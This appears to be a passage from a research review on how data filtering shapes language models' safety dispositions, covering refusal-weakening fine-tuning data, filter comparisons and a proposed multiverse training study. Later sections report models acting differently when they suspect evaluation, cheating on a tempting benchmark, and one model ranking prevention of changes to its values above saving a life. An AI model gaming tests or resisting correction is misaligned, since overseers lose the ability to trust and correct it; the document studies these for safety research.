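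Part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. A filter that flags unusual number frequencies might therefore catch some of the signal, but a filter that screens for meaning would not.

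Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights. In the LoRA study, the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student, so researchers who repeat only the training would underestimate how much the results vary.

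When developers fine-tune on text generated by another model, their choice of that teacher model may matter more than how they filter the text. The risk is greatest when the teacher is a modified copy of the model they are training.

### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Harmless fine-tuning data can also make a model less safe. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca or Dolly, two popular sets of instructions with answers, weakened models' refusals. Luxi He and colleagues then showed that a small part of the data causes most of this weakening. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that training on 100 chosen harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions.

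Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked inside Llama 3 before and after such training. The model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but its activations had shifted towards compliance. They used this to build a filter. First they found a compliance direction $v$ by subtracting the model's activations for refusals from those for harmful answers to the same 100 requests. Then they scored each training example by how far its answer would pull the model in that direction:

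$$\text{score} = (h_{\text{dataset answer}} - h_{\text{model's own answer}}) \cdot v$$

Runjin Chen and colleagues had proposed a similar use for persona vectors. The score depends on the model's reaction to an example, so it can be high even when the text contains nothing objectionable.

Zhang and colleagues compared their score with Llama Guard, a classifier that judges the text itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that each method ranked safest, then sent it harmful requests. The model trained on Llama Guard's selection complied with 55% of them, compared with 22% for a model trained on 1,000 random examples and 3% for the model trained on their own selection. Llama Guard's selection was worse than a random one even though Llama Guard also judged the answers in this test. These figures do not measure over-refusal.

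### Different filters on the same examples

Zhang and colleagues also took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly and removed 20% using five different filters. The table shows the share of harmful requests in one test set that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully after training on the remaining examples.

| Filter | What it uses | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 11.0% | 11.0% |
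| No filter | | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Bi-Anchoring | Gradients | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| SEAL | Training loss | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| LARF | Activations | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| DataShield | Activations | 32.5% | 47.0% |

All five filters remove the same amount of data for the same purpose, but the results differ by 26 points on Alpaca and 32 on Dolly. Across the ten filtered models, the choice of filter explains 65% of the variance, the dataset 33% and their interaction 2%. The filters rank in the same order on both datasets. No filter brings the model close to its original level of safety.

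The comparison lacks a model trained after removing a random 20% of the data. The table also gives only one result per cell, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance. Zhang and colleagues designed the filter that performed best, and they may have tuned it more carefully than the other filters.

Reddy and colleagues ran a larger comparison with better controls. They removed 20% of Tulu 3 in several ways and trained three small models on each version, with three seeds. Their own filter removes the examples whose gradients most resemble those of known unsafe answers. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. They call the result SafeTulu. The figures below are success rates for an automated attack that adds text to harmful requests.

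| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| SafeTulu | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The judge scored each example's safety using the detailed instructions that Maini and colleagues wrote for pretraining text. Filtering with this judge made almost no difference here, presumably because Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text. SafeTulu helped in all three models, and scores on tests of ability were mostly similar. It also did best against a second attack that unfolds over a conversation. Neither attack measures how a model responds to plain harmful requests, so the figures are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

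The two filters removed noticeably different examples. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2%. The gradient filter more often removed word problems with simple arithmetic, short programming tasks, and solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach models a habit of complying immediately, but they have not tested this by removing only those examples.

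A filter can also drop individual tokens and keep the rest of the example. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that its method of doing this gives better safety and better performance on the intended task than methods that drop whole examples. Rathi and Radford found something similar for medical text in pretraining.

### Which bad examples matter

The best evidence on chance comes from an experiment on emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and used 12 seeds for every version of the data. They estimated each example's influence from its gradient, much as Reddy and colleagues did, and compared this with the harm score from WildGuard, a text classifier. These are the approximate misalignment rates after removing 20% of the examples:

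| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Removing bad advice can therefore make a model worse if the filter removes the least influential examples. A filter designed for another purpose could do this by accident. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, so a quality filter that drops hesitant answers might leave a higher proportion of damaging ones. However, these traits only partly predict influence, and Paulo and colleagues cannot fully explain what makes an example influential.

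When half the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. It failed mainly at ranking examples that were all bad.

Removing most of the bad advice did not help either if nothing replaced it. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the full set. But when Wang and colleagues mixed 300 bad answers with 5,700 correct ones, the model showed no measurable misalignment. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of advice, but their results suggest that the share of bad examples matters more than their number. If so, a filter that discards many good examples could do harm even if it catches most of the bad ones.

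The best filter may also differ between models. Influence scores from two seeds of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than using Olmo's own. Reddy and colleagues had more success using one model's scores for others. They built SafeTulu with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, and it still helped Llama and Olmo. They were separating risky examples from a large and varied collection, which may be easier to do with another model's scores than ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice.

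## How to design a multiverse study of model dispositions

Most experiments so far have changed one filtering choice at a time, so they can't show how the choices interact. Researchers could find out by training small models on every combination of a few choices. Based on published compute figures, training 72 such models would take less computing than training a single model from *Alignment Pretraining*.

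### Twenty-four pipelines

A manageable grid has one choice with three options and three choices with two:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Toxicity filter | None, drop the most toxic 5% of pages, or drop the most toxic 25% |
| Text extractor | trafilatura or resiliparse |
| Deduplication | Exact copies only, or near copies too |
| Quality classifier | None or DCLM's |

This gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ pipelines, or 72 training runs with three seeds each. The toxicity settings roughly match the Apertus filter and a Perspective API threshold of 0.5 on C4. Since Perspective API is closing, the study would need another classifier for filtering, such as Dolma's, and a different one for scoring the models' output.

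All 72 models should have the same design, number of training tokens and post-training. The strictest pipeline must therefore leave enough text to train on without repeats. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the DCLM pipeline kept 2.1% of the raw tokens. At that rate, 20 billion filtered tokens would require about a trillion raw ones, and adding a strict toxicity filter would require more. Researchers should test each model before and after post-training, since the effect of 4chan text reversed after post-training.

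For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the Harvard team trained each OLMo-1B model on 20 to 26 billion tokens within 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 192 H100-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 for each 6.9-billion-parameter model. The full grid would therefore cost

$$72 \times 192 = 13{,}824 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 72 \times 20{,}000 = 1{,}440{,}000$$

Training the models would take about 14,000 H100-hours for small models or 1.4 million for large ones. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, around $1.75 per hour, that is about $24,000 or $2.5 million. Post-training on 4 billion tokens, the amount they used for example conversations, would increase the cost of the small models by as much as a fifth. Training the small models on 100 billion tokens each, as in DataDecide, would raise their total to around 54,000 H100-hours.

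### How small an effect the grid could detect

Suppose that retraining on the same data changes a model's misalignment rate with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. That is about the most that Magnusson and colleagues saw on most of their ability tests at 1 billion parameters. If researchers compare the average of $n_1$ runs with the average of $n_2$ others, the standard error of the difference is

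$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

For two pipelines with three seeds each, the standard error of the difference is $2\sqrt{2/3} \approx 1.6$ points. For a two-option choice, such as whether to remove near copies, 36 runs use each option, so the standard error is $2\sqrt{2/36} \approx 0.5$ points. Both groups contain the same mixture of extractors, classifiers and toxicity filters, so the effects of those choices cancel out.

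A study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 0.05 significance threshold if the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error. The table shows the effects this grid could detect with that probability. The last column sets $\sigma$ to 3.44 points, the amount by which a single model's refusal rate typically differed from its recipe's average in the study by Chang and colleagues.

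| Comparison | Standard error, σ = 2 | Detectable effect, σ = 2 | Detectable effect, σ = 3.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pipelines | 1.63 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Two toxicity settings | 0.58 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Two options of another choice | 0.47 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Interaction of two two-option choices | 0.94 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The grid therefore measures average effects well but ranks individual pipelines poorly. Its 24 pipelines form 276 pairs, and about 14 of those would differ significantly by chance even if filtering had no effect.

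Changing one choice at a time from a single baseline would be less efficient than the grid. It would take six pipelines (the baseline, two other toxicity settings and one change for each remaining choice). With the same 72 runs, each pipeline would get 12, and the standard error for each change would be 0.82. Matching the grid's 0.47 would take 216 runs.

Interactions take more runs to estimate precisely than average effects do. To find out whether the quality classifier changes the effect of deduplication, researchers measure that effect with and without the classifier and subtract. Each estimate uses only half the runs, so its standard error is 0.67, and the standard error of the difference is $0.67\sqrt{2} \approx 0.94$. This is twice the standard error of an average effect, and halving it would take four times as many runs, or 288. If the interaction is also half as large as the average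 effect, researchers would need 16 times as many runs to detect it equally often.

The interaction between toxicity filters and quality classifiers may be the most useful one to measure, since Longpre and colleagues did not test it. When the strictest toxicity filter is compared with no toxicity filter, the interaction's standard error is 1.15 points, so the grid would probably not detect an interaction much smaller than 3 points.

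These calculations assume that runs vary independently and by the same amount in every pipeline. The amount might differ if, for example, a strict filter makes training less stable. Researchers can check this with the grid, because the three runs of each pipeline differ only by seed. Pooled across all 24 pipelines, these runs would estimate $\sigma$ to within about 10%. Researchers should also count repeated post-training of one model separately from repeated pretraining, or they will mistake several versions of one model for several independent models.

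The test adds its own error. For a model with a true misalignment rate of 30%, the standard error of the score would be about 3 points on 200 independent questions and 0.7 points on the 4,174 questions in *Alignment Pretraining*. A short test could therefore lose much of the precision gained from the extra training runs.

### Cheaper versions

Researchers could train on a balanced half of the combinations. For each toxicity setting, they would keep four of the eight combinations of the other choices:

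| Extractor | Near copies | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | Kept | None |
| trafilatura | Removed | DCLM's |
| resiliparse | Kept | DCLM's |
| resiliparse | Removed | None |

In a balanced half of the design, every option appears twice and every pair of options appears once. This requires 12 pipelines and 36 runs, or 6,912 H100-hours at the smaller size. The standard error for a two-option choice rises only from 0.47 to 0.67. But the quality classifier now appears only with particular combinations of extractor and deduplication settings. If the classifier seems to raise the misalignment rate, the real cause could be an interaction between those other two choices, and no statistical method could tell which is responsible. A balanced half is therefore sensible for finding which choices deserve more study, but not for studying interactions.

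Researchers could also vary only the midtraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, midtraining used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens, researchers could pretrain three 6.9-billion-parameter models and midtrain each one in 24 different ways for about 185,000 H100-hours, 13% of the compute for the full grid. Comparisons between models with the same pretraining would be quite precise. However, evidence on whether an effect depends on the starting model would come from only three pretraining runs.

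Such a study also couldn't show the effect of filtering throughout pretraining. That effect can even be the opposite of the one the study measures, as it was for documents about misaligned AI.

Testing released models takes far less computing than training new ones, as Magnusson and colleagues point out about the more than 30,000 checkpoints they published from the DataDecide runs. Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three complete runs, though. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training. These models provide good evidence on quality classifiers, but they can't replace the grid because no two recipes differ only in toxicity filtering.

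Researchers could also stop large runs early. In DataDecide, partly trained models predicted the best recipe for ability as well as fully trained models that used the same amount of compute. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model would memorise. Dispositions may be harder to predict, since one model's misalignment rate in *Alignment Pretraining* fell during midtraining for unexplained reasons.

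Perhaps the best use of a limited budget is to run the whole grid at 1 billion parameters and then retrain the two most interesting pipelines at 6.9 billion. Training three seeds of each would take 120,000 H100-hours and cost around $210,000. With a $\sigma$ of 2 points, three seeds per pipeline would be enough to confirm a difference of 5 points but not one of 2.

A pilot should first check that the test works on small models, because a grid of 72 models would be wasted on a test that doesn't. In DataDecide, tiny runs could predict which recipes would do well on ARC-Easy, but BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, gave almost no useful signal until the models were full-sized.

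### Varying the test

Researchers can easily run many versions of a test on each model. For forced-choice questions, four wordings, two answer orders and five contexts make 40 versions. For open-ended questions, four wordings, two judges and five contexts make another 40. That gives 80 scores per model and 5,760 in total, although they come from only 72 training runs.

Researchers leave out context more often than any other choice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between two countries on traits such as democracy or "better vibes". The models chose either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rankings differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two contexts on the same trait. Rewording the prompt produced significant differences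 in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance.

In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money and an AI avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but some comparisons that matter for safety changed with the context. In the school-essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog context and for none in the other three contexts, so a study that used only the plain question would have missed this preference.

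Trhlik and colleagues also argue that the plain question is a context too, and often an unusual one. When asked the plain question, all five models leaned further towards rich countries than their average across contexts. The study can't show whether a model's preferences change with the context or whether the model is guessing what a user would want in, say, a Reddit post. For a filtering study, this distinction matters less than whether the context changes the gap between pipelines.

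Suppose a filter lowers the misalignment rate from 30% to 24% when the question is asked plainly. If the rates are 40% and 34% when the question appears in a news article, the filter has the same effect in both contexts. If they are 40% and 42%, the filter helps in one context and hurts in the other. The grid can measure such reversals quite precisely, because the same models answer in both contexts and any general tendency due to the seed cancels out. But the least capable of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the least sensitive to context, so a study that uses models with 1 billion parameters may underestimate the problem.

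Researchers who choose among tests after seeing the scores can reach almost any conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number in a question pulls a language model's estimate towards it, as it does with people. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 specifications, which varied the model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers.

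### Models that suspect a test

Some models now behave differently because they think someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技.

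A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show whether the result is wrong, or in which direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. A false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one.

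peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems at first to contradict this. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, one added line reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. But the line said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to stating the objective. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

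This is a particular problem for filters that remove text about AI, because they may change how well a model recognises a test. If a model recognises a share $a$ of test questions, and misbehaves at a rate of $m_1$ on those and $m_0$ on the rest, its measured rate is

$$a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose two models both misbehave 7% of the time when they recognise a test and 34% of the time when they don't. If the unfiltered model recognises 80% of the questions as tests and the filtered model recognises 20%, their overall misbehaviour rates are 12.4% and 28.6%. The filter appears to have more than doubled misbehaviour, but the models differ only in how often they recognise a test. Tice and colleagues still see a possible case for removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model work out when someone is watching.

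Models with 1 billion parameters probably rarely recognize when they are being tested, but a study of larger models should treat test recognition as another design choice to vary. Researchers could give each model the same task while telling it nothing about the test, telling it that the task is a test, stating the test's true objective, or stating a false one. If the gap between pipelines changes with what the models are told, at least part of it reflects how they interpret the test.

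### Choosing the options before seeing the results

The criterion suggested earlier, that a competent developer would use the pipeline, leaves room for judgement, so researchers should apply it before they know which options make models look good. They can record why they included each option, such as a published pipeline that uses it, and why they left out any other plausible option. For example, they might leave out C4's word list because it is outdated, but not because it made the pilot models refuse too much.

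They can then preregister the whole grid. Vaccaro's template is for experiments on finished models and asks researchers to record the following before collecting data:

- the exact version and settings of each model
- the full text of every prompt
- the instructions and version of any model that acts as a judge
- how they will treat refusals and unusable answers
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory
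- how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot

A filtering study would add the pipelines, seeds and post-training data. The researchers should also state how they will combine the results, for instance by reporting each choice's average effect and the worst result in any context. Vaccaro recommends registering every specification and publishing all the results, which addresses the worry that any single registered specification is arbitrary.

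A preregistered study can still adapt if researchers write the rules for doing so in advance. One rule might be that if the pilot models answer at chance, the main measure will be the probability that models assign to the misaligned action. Researchers can also report unexpected findings as exploratory and test them with new runs.

Vaccaro recounts that Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because researchers can easily try many and report the one that worked. In a filtering study, this concern applies mainly to the tests, because trying another prompt is easy and few teams can afford to train another 72 models.

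A dishonest researcher could explore the results before registering the study. This is especially easy with released models, which anyone can test in private. Published code shows only the analysis that the researchers kept, so it wouldn't expose this. A record of the pilot and all the raw answers would make cheating riskier but not impossible.

### Is the money better spent on good data?

A developer might object that the goal is a well-behaved model and that there are more direct ways to produce one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's misalignment rate far more than filtering did. A developer with $2.5 million could test many such additions instead of measuring whether deduplication changes the rate by 1 point.

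The objection is strong against running the full grid at 6.9 billion parameters, because no developer should spend that much on choices that may turn out not to matter. The objection is much weaker against the small grid, which costs less than training one of the larger models.

Choosing good data directly also requires knowing which data is good, and reasonable guesses have often been wrong, as with 4chan text and Anthropic's classifiers. Training on good data may also reduce a model's abilities. The model trained with aligned documents throughout averaged 45% on seven tests of ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, but there was only one run of each, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

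Biderman and colleagues give a broader reason to study training choices. Developers can predict a model's loss before training it, but they usually discover its behaviour afterwards and then try to correct it. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict behaviour from the training setup, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the behaviour they want. They also warn that a developer who tries enough recipes could find a good one without understanding why it works. A grid has the same limitation if researchers use it only to pick the best recipe, but it can at least show which choices to investigate.

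Finding no effect would also be useful. If the grid showed that the choice of extractor changes the misalignment rate by less than a percentage point, developers of similar models could choose the fastest extractor without worrying much about that disposition. But the conclusion might not hold for larger models, since the small trial by Minder and colleagues greatly understated the effect they later found in a larger one.
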